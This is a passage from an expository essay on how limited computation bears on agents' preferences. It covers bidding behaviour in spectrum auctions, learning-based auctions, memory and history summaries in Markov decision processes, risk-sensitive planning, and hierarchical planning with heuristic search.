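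Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2017), in *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*, compared the bids in the supplementary round with the packages available:

| Auction | Packages open to one bidder | Supplementary bids |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 | up to 750 | 39.6 per bidder on average |
| Canada, 2014 | about 3.75 × 10^17 for the national carriers | 12, 543 and 547 from the three national carriers |
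| Austria, 2013 | up to 12,810 | about 4,000 from three bidders together |
| Laboratory | up to 2,400 | 8.3 per bidder on average |

The Canadian rules limited each bidder to several hundred packages, but *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* notes that bidders generally stayed below the limit.

These counts are better evidence of how bidders state values than of what values they have. A phone company may have a spreadsheet that can value any package, but the auction accepts only a list of packages and prices. Bidders also have strategic reasons to make or withhold bids. Most of the Austrian bids were for very large packages, and Kroemer and colleagues suggest that the bidders may have wanted to raise the prices their rivals paid.

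In the laboratory, where the experimenters knew what each package was worth to each bidder, the clock auction achieved 89.3% of the greatest possible value. A format in which people bid on licences individually achieved 98.5%. This is evidence that people with limited time may do better when they can think about one item at a time.

However, the small number of bids explains only part of the loss. Kroemer and colleagues simulated bidders who always named their best package in the clock phase and then bid truthfully. With the laboratory values, these bidders reached 95.3% with no supplementary bids and 99.1% when they could add 50 packages each. With values estimated from the British auction, they reached 99.2% with 50 extra packages. But when the simulation copied people's actual clock-phase choices, even truthful bidding on every package gave only 95.0%, because the auction's rules used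 those choices to limit later bids. A well-chosen sample of packages can therefore be nearly as good as the full list, provided the bidder's early choices are consistent.

### Learning values from a hundred questions

A program can help choose that sample. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, designed an auction that trains a neural network to predict each bidder's values and uses these networks to choose the next questions. It starts with 40 demand questions, which ask what the bidder would buy at given prices, followed by up to 60 value questions, which ask how much a particular package is worth to the bidder.

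Simulations with 100 questions per bidder compared this hybrid auction with the standard clock auction and with earlier learning auctions that asked only one type of question. The table shows how far each auction fell short of the greatest possible value, as a percentage of that value. The last row is from a simulation modeled on Canada's 2014 auction.

| Simulated market | Hybrid | Value questions only | Demand questions only | Standard clock auction |
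|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00 | not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Multiple regions | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

In the first three markets, a hundred answers were enough to find an almost perfect allocation, even though the packages interact. The hybrid auction needed at most 58 questions there to beat the final results of the other two learning auctions. The Canadian simulation was harder, with a remaining loss of 4.81 percentage points. Soumalias and colleagues estimate that two percentage points there are worth over $100 million, so this loss would be worth over $240 million.

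The mix of questions matters because a network can predict the value of most packages well and still fail on the ones a bidder would choose. In one test, a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. A network trained on 60 random value questions scored 0.73 on other random packages but −10.07 on packages the bidder would choose at some set of prices. Replacing 40 of the value questions with demand questions raised the scores to 0.84 and 0.42. Demand questions alone aren't enough, because each package's price in them is the sum of its items' prices. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions no number of demand questions can secure much more than half the possible value.

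All these bidders were simulated and answered every question correctly, so the results concern how much a bidder has to state. A real bidder has to find its best package at the given prices to answer a demand question, and that search may be hard. Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge that each round of a real auction involves complex business modelling.

*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce the number of rounds by training a network in advance to set the prices that will reveal the most about what bidders want. In an example constructed to show the advantage, informative prices eliminate half of the remaining possible sets of valuations each time, while prices chosen only to end the auction immediately eliminate one. In the paper's tests on standard auction problems, however, an older Bayesian pricing method used fewer questions on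 average in three of four markets, counting only the auctions that every method completed.

### What makes interaction expensive

A large group of interacting items can sometimes be valued with little computation. Suppose a buyer wants some of thirty identical items, and their value to him depends in some complicated way on how many he has. Every item then interacts with every other, so a table for the whole group would need over a billion entries. But thirty numbers are enough to describe his preferences, one for each quantity. He can go through the items one at a time and keep a running count, which replaces the large table with a chain of small ones. Soumalias and colleagues use the same shortcut in networks that treat identical licences as copies.

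Valuing a package therefore takes a lot of computation when its items interact heavily and in no pattern that the agent can use. Non-separability alone is a poor guide to how much computation is needed. For the thirty plots, including the interactions between neighbours raises the total from 60 numbers to 116, and a developer who left those interactions out would never find her $80 profit.

This weakens step 3 of the argument from cost. Limited computing power gives an agent a reason to simplify its values, but the simpler values can still include the interactions that matter most. An agent that can't represent every interaction may treat some items as separate, as Savage's picnicker does with the rest of his month, while valuing others together.

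## When a short summary of the past is enough

The buyer of identical items avoids a huge table by keeping a running count. Similarly, an agent that makes choices over time can often keep a history summary, a record of everything about the past that it needs to value possible futures, instead of treating every possible history as a separate decision point. Two histories can share a summary if the agent would rank all possible futures the same way after either one. The agent must also be able to update the summary using only the old summary and the latest event, or it would have to keep the whole history.

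### Keeping a running total

In the simplest case, the agent cares only about its total wealth, and each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, gives an example with two choices in a row. Each time, the agent can take $400 or toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing. Its utility for a total of x dollars is ln(1 + x), the natural logarithm of 1 + x. If the agent already has r₁ dollars, a further payment of r₂ is worth

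u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁)

which Megiddo calls the conditional utility of r₂. The second choice then looks like this:

| Already in hand | Value of a further $400 | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.994 | 3.454 |
| $400 | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| $1,000 | 0.336 | 0.346 |

The agent gambles if it has $1,000 and takes the $400 otherwise. Its preferences are not separable across time, because the better second choice depends on how the first one turned out, but the agent only needs to remember how much money it has.

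Suppose the agent receives ten payoffs, each a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible sequences of payoffs, but only 101 possible totals. If the agent makes a choice before each payoff, dynamic programming needs one entry for the first choice, 11 for the second, 21 for the third and so on, for 460 in all. With a separate entry for each history, it would need about 2.6 billion.

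A running total helps because many histories lead to the same total. If the first payoff were 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on, doubling each time, all 1,024 possible histories of ten payoffs would have different totals. The agent would then have as many totals to consider as histories. It could still reduce the number of possible totals by rounding. If it rounds each of ten payoffs down to a whole dollar, its recorded total is too low by less than $10.

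### Markov decision processes

Computer scientists usually study such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and a set of acts available in each state. Each act earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The standard goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The probabilities and rewards depend on the current state and act but not on how the agent reached that state. Wentworth's number game is a Markov decision process without chance.

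The earlier thirty-stage problem has about 3.8 × 10^17 decision points if every history counts separately. But if the histories lead to only 1,000 different states, the agent has to consider at most 30,000 combinations of state and stage.

An agent with logarithmic utility doesn't fit this framework directly, because the value of its next payoff depends on earlier ones. It fits if the running total becomes part of the state. With 1,000 original states and 101 possible totals, there are at most 101,000 combined states, and the agent can work backward through them as usual.

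### Rewards that depend on earlier events

A summary can also record a single fact instead of a total. Suppose a courier earns $10 for reaching an office, but only if she has collected a parcel since her last delivery. To determine her reward, we need to know only her location and whether she is carrying a parcel.

An automaton can keep track of this. It has a fixed set of modes and a rule for moving between them as events occur. The courier's automaton has two modes, "carrying" and "not carrying". Collecting a parcel switches it to "carrying", and delivering one switches it back. When each state consists of a location and a mode, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove took this approach in 1996. Later researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, call such automata reward machines. The mark that records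 whether Bob has ever acted dishonourably is another automaton with two modes.

The number of states is at most the number of locations times the number of modes, so everything depends on how many modes the agent needs. Small changes to a goal can make a big difference:

| What earns the reward | What the agent must remember | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting 20 offices in a fixed order | How many it has visited | 21 |
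| Visiting 20 offices in any order | Which ones it has visited | 1,048,576 |
| Pressing a button when a light was on exactly 30 steps ago | The light's last 30 settings | 1,073,741,824 |

The fixed order restricts the courier more, but it makes her planning easier. Although the last goal takes one short sentence to state, each sequence of thirty settings leads to different future rewards, so any automaton needs at least one mode per sequence.

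### Goals that need no memory

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) determined which agents can ignore the past without losing anything when the number of steps is fixed and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Their agent works backward and, in each state, stores the whole probability distribution of its future rewards. It then chooses the act whose distribution it prefers, without knowing what it has already earned.

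They prove that if small changes in the distribution never make the agent's valuation jump, this method finds the best plan in every Markov decision process for only two kinds of goal. One is the expected total, and the other is exponential utility. (Other formulas that always produce the same ranking of distributions also count.)

The proof uses two requirements. First, the independence condition says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse the agent's ranking of them. Together with continuity, this condition makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Second, adding the same sure amount to both lotteries must not reverse the ranking either. The logarithmic agent fails the second requirement because it switches to the coin toss when it already has $1,000.

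An agent with exponential utility 1 − e^(−x/1000) passes. Money it already has shrinks all the differences in utility between its options by the same proportion. However rich the agent is, the coin toss is worth a sure $380 to it, so it always takes the $400.

Megiddo argues that an agent offered enough of these choices would rather gamble every time, because it becomes almost certain to end up with more money. After a hundred coin tosses, the probability of having more than the $40,000 it could have taken for sure is already about 97%. A logarithmic agent would prefer gambling a hundred times to never gambling. The exponential agent would still take the $400 every time, because it values nearly every result almost as much as the best possible one, so only the rare bad runs matter to it. Megiddo's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for every expected-utility maximiser.

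Marthe and colleagues' theorem supports the argument from computation better than the hardness proofs do. It shows that an agent limited to a single backward pass with no memory must satisfy independence to plan perfectly in every problem. But the agent with weighted expected utility gets around this limit by making several passes, and others can add a running total to the state. Marthe and colleagues say that adding a total doesn't contradict their theorem, though they describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

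### What a running total makes possible

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, worked out how far a running total extends the method. Their agent also stores whole distributions, but it chooses by looking at its total so far plus its future rewards. For problems with a limited number of steps, they prove that the method finds a best plan if the agent's way of scoring distributions meets two conditions:

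- If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is still at least as good when chance picks the starting point.
- If the agent discounts later rewards, shrinking every result by the discount factor doesn't reverse a ranking.

Every form of expected utility meets the first condition, and the second holds whenever there is no discounting. So if the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, an agent that doesn't discount can maximise any utility function over its total in this way. If a scoring rule breaks either condition, there is some Markov decision process in which choosing the act that looks best at each step gives a worse plan, even if the agent starts with correct values.

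Problems with no fixed end are harder. Suppose an agent can either collect $1 now, which ends the problem, or wait. It discounts later rewards but aims only to maximise its chance of getting any reward at all. Waiting one more step doesn't reduce that chance, as long as the agent eventually collects the dollar. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting will therefore wait forever and get nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that small changes in the distribution change its score by a proportionately small amount. They leave open whether this requirement is necessary, and whether the method can handle any rule other than expected utility in discounted problems with no fixed end, though they give examples for problems that do end.

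They built a learning program on these principles and tested it on the video game Pong. The same trained network could aim for different specific scores, depending on the starting total they gave it.

### Goals that need one number about the whole plan

An agent may care mainly about its worst results. Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure in finance, is the average result in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half. By this measure, $400 for certain is worth 400 and a coin toss for $1,000 is worth 0. But suppose another coin is tossed first, and the agent gets nothing if it lands tails. The worst half of both options is then zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires it to still prefer the $400, so this agent doesn't maximise expected utility.

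It can still plan with a running total. For the worst share τ of results, the measure equals

max over thresholds c of [ c − (expected shortfall below c) ÷ τ ]

For any fixed threshold c, the expected shortfall depends only on how likely each total is, so minimising it is an ordinary expected-utility problem. Bäuerle and Ott used this fact in 2011 to reduce the original problem to tracking a running total and choosing c. In the example with ten payoffs, the best c is always one of the 101 possible totals, so the agent can find the best plan in at most 101 passes through its table.

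Agents that care about variance are harder to help. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) studies an agent that wants its expected total reward to be at least some amount and the variance of that total to be no more than some limit. Such an agent can behave oddly, turning down a free reward because it has already received one. In one example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it wants no variance, it chooses 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so its total is always 1.

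The general problem is NP-hard, even if the agent remembers everything. The proof uses a process that ends immediately with probability 1/2, leaving the agent with 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of numbers and decides whether to add or subtract each one. Its total has zero variance only if it is always 0, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

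This is difficult only when the numbers are large. With thirty whole numbers no greater than 100, the running total always lies between −3,000 and 3,000, so there are at most 6,001 totals to track, even though there are over a billion ways to split the list. With thirty numbers of thirty digits each, almost every split could give a different total.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that planning is harder for an agent without a running total, because the problem remains NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. They again use a 3-SAT puzzle. Chance picks a clause, and the agent picks a variable in it. The agent earns 1 if the clause needs the variable to be true and −1 if it needs it to be false. It then moves to a state for that variable, where it must choose a second reward of 1 or −1. To avoid any variance, it has to cancel its first reward. An agent that remembers the first reward can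 settle each case separately by picking the opposite. Without that memory, the agent needs a fixed choice for each variable that works for every clause, and finding those choices means solving the puzzle.

Fixing the expected total removes much of the difficulty of the mean-variance problem, though no single number made the problem easy in general. Variance is the expected square of the total minus the square of the expected total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore divide the possible expected totals into narrow intervals and use linear programming to find the smallest expected square in each. Their method gets as close to the best answer as the agent likes, in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of steps, the largest reward and the precision required. They first round any rewards that aren't whole numbers. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon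 Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that there was still no efficient way to solve such problems.

### Remembering where one has been

In exploration, dependence on history is harder to remove. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough time to visit every spot in both. The best plan is to explore one room and then the other. But when the agent returns to the middle, it can't determine which room it has already visited if it sees only its current position. If it chooses a room by tossing a fair coin each time, it explores the same room twice in half of all attempts.

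If the goal is even coverage on average over infinitely many attempts, the coin is good enough, and an efficient method finds the best plan. If the goal is even coverage within each attempt, the agent generally needs memory, and Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard. Treating each history as a state would restore dynamic programming, but with S places and T steps there are up to S^T histories.

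The order of the visits doesn't affect how even the coverage is, so the agent only has to remember where it is and how often it has visited each place. For three places and nine steps, this replaces 19,683 possible histories with 55 sets of counts. For a hundred places and a hundred steps, there are still about 4.5 × 10^58 sets of counts, which is far fewer than the number of histories but far too many to enumerate.

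The agent can instead use an approximate summary, such as its last few positions or a count that gradually gives less weight to older visits. In a three-place version of the two rooms, Mutti and colleagues found that remembering the last two positions is enough. In another three-place problem, where the agent has to move against a current, any record shorter than the full history reduces its coverage somewhat.

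Coverage is a reward with diminishing returns. A drone that has photographed a field gains little from photographing it again, so the value of its next position depends on which places it has already seen. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) shows that planning for such rewards is hard in general, even approximately, and even when there are few enough states to list in a table.

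In the auctions, by contrast, diminishing returns let a simple procedure guarantee half of the greatest possible value. This is probably because an auctioneer can assign any item at any time, while a drone has to fly to each place and may run out of battery on the way to a better one. Prajapat and colleagues do guarantee a fraction of the best value under additional assumptions about how the agent can move. Their method trains the agent to choose actions by how much they add to what it has already covered. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) notes that rewards with diminishing returns have received very little attention in reinforcement learning, so better methods may well exist.

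Some coverage problems are still easy. For example, a drone that flies along a pipeline in one direction needs to store only how far it has flown.

### When preferences reduce to rewards at each step

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) approach memory through preferences. They start with an agent that maximises expected utility over complete trajectories and ask what else is needed for its utility to be broken down step by step.

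Their first additional axiom is memorylessness. If the agent prefers one future to another when it starts from a given state, it must have the same preference whatever happened before it reached that state. They prove that the value of a trajectory then has the form

value = r + m × value of the rest

where r is a reward for the first step and m is a positive multiplier. Both depend only on that step. The exponential agent is an example. For a payment of $400, r is about 0.33 and m about 0.67, so the payment makes everything that follows matter about a third less without changing its order. The logarithmic agent violates the axiom unless its total is part of the state.

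A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch with the same opening. Replacing that opening in both with another that leads to the same state must not reverse the agent's preference between them, even if their other branches differ. The utility of a trajectory is then the sum of its rewards. Under a still stronger axiom, only the starting and final states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that this suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating.

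Satisfying these axioms would save work for an agent with limited computing power. Under memorylessness, it can store two numbers for each possible step instead of one for each trajectory, and at least one best plan depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also find it reasonable that if the current state contains everything the agent needs to *predict* the future, it should contain everything the agent needs to *compare* futures. However, comparing futures can require more information than predicting them. Knowing whether she has already tossed her coin doesn't help the mother predict how another toss would land, but she needs to know it to decide whether to toss again.

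When a goal isn't memoryless, they suggest adding information about the past to the state. But the axiom, like Wentworth's coherence conditions, rules nothing out if the state includes the whole history. An agent with limited computing power needs a *small* state, and whether it can have one depends on its goal and the problem it faces.

Changing the goal to avoid keeping a record can be a mistake. Suppose the logarithmic agent faces a hundred choices between $400 and the coin toss. If it valued each payoff as though it had no other money, it would take $400 every time, although it actually prefers to gamble every time. Finding its best plan requires a table with at most 171,700 entries, which any modern computer can fill quickly, so the agent has no good reason to give up its actual preferences to avoid that work.

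An agent that wants to cover a hundred places evenly has a better reason to simplify, since it can't store every set of counts. But it can keep a rougher record of where it has been, and a finer one if it gets more memory, without giving up its preference for even coverage. Adopting memoryless preferences wouldn't by itself make it an expected-utility maximiser, because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume the axioms of expected utility, including independence, before adding their own.

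## Whether hierarchical planning and heuristic search work without separable values

Planning is hard even for agents with very simple goals. In the planning language STRIPS, a state is a list of conditions that are each true or false, such as "the door is open". Each act has preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects that change some of the conditions. The agent wants certain conditions to hold at the end and cares about nothing else. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that determining whether any plan reaches such a goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each act has at most two preconditions and two effects.

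PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Planning is so hard partly because even the shortest plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with thirty discs, for example, takes more than a billion moves.

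Earlier sections gave running times in terms of the size of a decision tree or the number of states. But thirty true-or-false conditions allow more than a billion states, so a table with an entry for every state, like the one for Wentworth's number game, soon becomes impractical.

Finding the best plan can be hard even when a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its acts. In the simplest case, the cost is the number of acts. If each act requires one condition to be true and makes one condition true, an agent can quickly find a plan, but Bylander shows that finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-hard. One act may help with several goals, and it is difficult to choose the smallest set of acts that achieves them all.

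These results apply to all planners, including hierarchical ones. Agents with separable preferences therefore need shortcuts too, and an agent that values whole plans is at a disadvantage only if those shortcuts don't work for it.

### Splitting a goal into subgoals

An old shortcut is to divide a goal into subgoals. In 1987, Richard Korf analysed how much work this saves. Suppose a plan has twelve steps with ten options at each, which gives 10^12 possible sequences. If the goal consists of three independent subgoals that take four steps each, the agent can search for each one separately, covering 10^4 sequences per subgoal and 30,000 in total. At a million sequences a second, this takes 0.03 seconds, while searching all the twelve-step sequences would take eleven and a half days.

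Subgoals are often not independent, because working on one can undo another. Korf (1985) illustrates this with a small Rubik's Cube that has two pieces along each edge. The natural subgoals are to place a few pieces at a time, but every known method has to disturb pieces that are already in place. Korf's program searches for useful sequences of moves and stores them, so that it can later use each sequence as a single move. A sequence may disturb the solved pieces as long as it puts them back by the end.

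The cube is hard to divide even though the solver's preferences are as simple as possible. Preferences can also make a plan hard to divide, even when the three subgoals never get in one another's way. If the plan's value depends on how the agent achieves the subgoals together, the best way to achieve one depends on how the agent achieves the others, and in the worst case the agent has to compare all 10^12 combinations.

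The agent keeps much of the saving if the interaction depends on only a few features. For example, the three subgoals might be errands that the agent can do on any of five days, and it might dislike doing two on the same day. It can search the same 30,000 sequences and keep the best one for each errand on each day. That leaves fifteen stored results and 125 combinations to compare. If the agent instead cared which of a hundred time slots it used for each errand, there would be a million combinations, which a computer could still check in a second or so. The agent would have to compare all 10^12 combinations only if every detail of one errand affected the value of the others.

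### Recipes for common tasks

Hierarchical task networks also reduce the number of plans, because the planner searches only those that follow a designer's recipes. Each recipe breaks a task into smaller tasks, and a task often has several alternative recipes. With ten recipes for each of the three subgoals, there are 1,000 complete plans instead of 10^12, and the agent can probably value every one as a whole.

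This method places no conditions on the agent's values, but the best plan may not follow any recipe. Researchers call the best plan that the recipes allow "hierarchically optimal", and it may be much worse than the best plan overall. *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2016) also notes that there had been very little work on guiding such planners towards good plans. The recipes themselves often had to provide the guidance, which puts a heavy burden on whoever writes them.

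Even with good recipes, an agent can choose a poor plan if it settles the main decisions before the details. In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell describe a room-tidying robot that has to decide which object to put away next, where to stand, how to grip the object and how to move its arm. These decisions affect one another. For example, the robot may be able to reach the nearest cup only by a long detour around a table. They warn that making the decisions from the top down can produce a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

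Some planners avoid part of this problem by choosing the levels carefully. Knoblock's (1994) program ALPINE looks for ways to simplify a problem so that the outline of a plan stays intact while the planner fills in the details. This greatly reduced search in his experiments. But an outline that stays intact isn't necessarily the best one.

### Discarding combinations without valuing them

If valuing a whole plan takes a long time, even 1,000 plans may be too many to evaluate. The agent can often discard most of them with a little arithmetic. Suppose the ten versions of each subplan score 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The value of a complete plan is the sum of its three scores plus a bonus between 0 and 2 that depends on how well the three versions fit together. Adding the scores takes almost no time, but finding the bonus requires evaluating the whole plan.

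The agent first values the plan that combines the best version of each subplan, which gives a sum of 30. In the worst case, the bonus is 0, so the plan is worth 30. Any combination with a sum below 28 is then worth less than 30 even with the largest bonus, so the agent can drop it. Only ten combinations have a sum of 28 or more, including the one already valued. The agent therefore finds the best of 1,000 plans by valuing ten, without assuming that the parts are separate.

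A larger possible bonus makes this less effective, as the table shows for the same worst case.

| Largest possible bonus | Plans to value, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 10 | 283 |
| 20 | 916 |
| 27 | 1,000 |

The number of plans left to value depends on the size of the bonus compared with the differences between versions. If the versions scored 10, 9.9, 9.8 and so on, a bonus of up to 2 would leave 916 plans to value. Penalties have the same effect as bonuses, so a range from −1 to 1 is no better or worse than a range from 0 to 2.

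The method also works for longer plans if the total bonus stays small. Thirty subplans with ten versions each give 10^30 combinations, but if the total bonus is at most 2, only 496 of them need to be checked. The agent can list these directly by starting with the best version of each subplan and moving to lower-valued ones. But if each pair of neighbouring subplans can add up to 2, the total bonus can reach 58, and about 2 × 10^23 combinations need to be checked.

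An agent in this position should instead use the developer's method for her row of plots. If only neighbours interact, the agent needs just 29 tables of 100 entries each, which it can work through from one end to the other. This method works however large the bonuses are, as long as interactions are limited. Pruning still works when interactions are widespread, provided the bonuses are small. Planning becomes seriously difficult only when the interactions are both large and widespread.

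Pruning requires the agent to know how large the bonus can be. If it assumes a limit of 2 and some combination has a bonus of 6, it may discard the best plan without noticing.

### Heuristic search

Heuristic search applies the same kind of reasoning to unfinished plans, as Jeantet's branch and bound did for rank-dependent utility. The best-known method, A*, looks for the shortest route to a goal. It ranks each unfinished route by its length so far plus an estimate of the remaining length, and extends the one with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route.

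As usually stated, A* relies on separable costs. It adds the cost of the route so far to the estimated cost of the rest, and when two routes reach the same place, it keeps only the one with the lower cost. This would be a mistake for Bob, because the lower-cost route might be the dishonourable one, but his yes-or-no mark solves the problem here too. If no short record of the past is enough, an agent can still search using bounds on the value of whole plans, but it has to keep every route until a bound rules it out.

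The estimate doesn't have to describe how the parts fit together, as long as it is never too high. Suppose an agent has two errands at the same shop, and each would take 30 minutes alone, including the walk. Adding them gives 60 minutes, but doing both in one trip takes only 35, so a planner that used the sum might discard the best plan. Using only the time for the longer errand gives a safe estimate of 30 minutes.

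*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) gives a harder example, in which a robot has to press six switches to open six doors. It can press them in 720 orders. Finding the shortest tour of the switches is NP-hard, but the robot can quickly find the shortest network of lines that connects them all. No tour can be shorter than this network, so the network's length is a lower limit on the length of the tour, even though it ignores some of the ways the robot's actions affect one another.

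### Bounds on plans without details

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe extended this idea to hierarchical planning in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (2007). A high-level action such as "go to the kitchen" stands for many detailed sequences of movements. The agent will choose among these sequences in its own interest, so there is no need to assume that the worst one will happen. This is why they call their approach angelic.

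The planner keeps two descriptions of what each high-level act can achieve, one optimistic and one cautious. If a plan can't reach the goal under the optimistic description, the planner discards it along with every detailed plan it stands for. The planner can commit to any plan that reaches the goal under the cautious description and work out the details later.

Vega-Brown and Roy use a version of this approach that also puts lower and upper bounds on the cost of each high-level act. Suppose the first half of a journey by road takes 20 to 30 minutes and the second half 25 to 35, for a total of 45 to 65. If the journey by river takes 70 to 90 minutes, the agent can rule out every river plan without working out any of them in detail.

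Adding the limits like this assumes that the halves don't affect each other. If they do, and the effect could shorten or lengthen either journey by up to 5 minutes, the road takes 40 to 70 minutes and the river 65 to 95. The method still works, but it saves less computation because the ranges now overlap and the agent has to work out more details before it can choose.

Ordinary heuristic search is a special case of hierarchical planning in which the only high-level action is "do whatever it takes to reach the goal". Vega-Brown and Roy prove that their planner finds the best detailed plan, not just the best one the hierarchy allows, if its limits are correct and filling in the details never loses a possible plan. They solved problems with 10^13 states using a version that accepts near-optimal plans.

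Other hierarchical planners depend more heavily on separable costs. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, combines angelic limits with a method that solves a subtask once and reuses the answer wherever the differences between situations don't affect that subtask. The resulting planner can find hierarchically optimal plans exponentially faster than earlier planners. For example, a robot that has worked out the best way to pick up a cup can reuse the answer when the contents of the fridge change, but only if those contents don't affect which way is best.

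The proof in *Efficient Planning in Large-scale Systems Using Hierarchical Finite State Machines* (2025) relies on additive costs. It divides the planner's route and any rival route into matching stretches that begin and end at the same places, shows that no stretch of the planner's route costs more than its match, and concludes that the whole route doesn't cost more either. The last step requires costs that add up, or at least a rule under which lowering the cost of one stretch never makes the whole route worse. It would fail for a traveller who enjoys variety, because the best individual stretches might all run along the same kind of motorway.

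### Two doors and an endless loop

The same choice between reusing solutions and fitting them to the rest of the plan arises in learning programs. In Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, and the program stores the value of each subtask and the value of finishing the larger task afterwards. In one example, a taxi is one move away from a passenger. Moving there and picking up the passenger each have a reward of −1, and everything after that is worth 12, so the taxi's position is worth −1 − 1 + 12 = 10.

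Dietterich's example of what can go wrong is a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next in as few moves as possible. The first room has two doors. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. If the subtask is simply "leave the room", the robot learns to take the nearest door. When the lower door is one move closer, the robot saves one move in the first room but takes four more in the second.

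Dietterich calls the robot's plan recursively optimal, because the robot does each subtask as well as possible given how it does the smaller subtasks within it. A hierarchically optimal plan would use the upper door. The measure for both plans is the total number of moves, which is additive, so the loss comes from defining the subtask too narrowly, not from the robot's preferences.

The remedy is to give the subtask one number for each door. If leaving by the upper door counts as −2 and leaving by the lower door as −6, the best way to leave the room is also part of the best plan. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin described a program that guesses these numbers, plans, then corrects the numbers and plans again until it reaches a hierarchically optimal plan. An agent with weighted expected utility adjusts λ in a similar way. Dietterich warns that the repeated planning isn't always faster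 than solving the original problem as a whole.

He settles for recursive optimality because a program can then solve a subtask without considering where it occurs, and reuse the solution elsewhere. This is some of the best practical evidence for step 3 of the argument from cost, since a designer accepted worse plans in exchange for values that a program could store and reuse. But the designer didn't have to accept worse plans everywhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that a programmer can pass relevant information, such as the robot's destination, to selected subtasks and leave the others as they are.

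Dietterich also describes something very like a money pump. Suppose the robot can move back into the first room, and the programmer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal *or* leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish is to go back through the door. It then has to leave the first room again, so it repeats the loop forever, losing 1 unit of reward with every move. This happens even though nobody is exploiting the robot and it carries out each subtask perfectly.

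This supports step 4, because an agent that values parts separately can lose without limit, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs different preferences. Dietterich fixes the problem by counting the second subtask as successful only if the robot reaches the goal.

### Searching through whole trajectories

Monte Carlo tree search depends much less on valuing parts, because the score can come at the very end of a simulated future and depend on everything that happened in it. The agent starts from its current situation and simulates thousands of possible futures. In each simulation, it first follows acts that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It then adds one new branch to its tree, finishes the simulation with random or rule-of-thumb choices, and scores the result. For every branch, it keeps an average of the scores that branch has led to. When the agent runs out of time,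 it takes the act that looks best, observes what happens and starts again.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) applies this to agents that care about how often they visit each state and perform each act during a single attempt. Mutti and colleagues studied one such goal, covering states evenly within one attempt. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even when the score is a smooth function with a single lowest value. In the proof, the agent goes through a list of numbers, choosing which to include, and its score is the squared difference between the sum of the chosen numbers and a target.

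The agent keeps a running table of its visits and gives later visits less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit at the first step adds 1 to the table, a visit at the next step adds 0.9, and one at the step after that adds 0.81. The table is easy to update, but it doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent might face, because different histories lead to different tables. The agent avoids this problem by planning only from its actual history.

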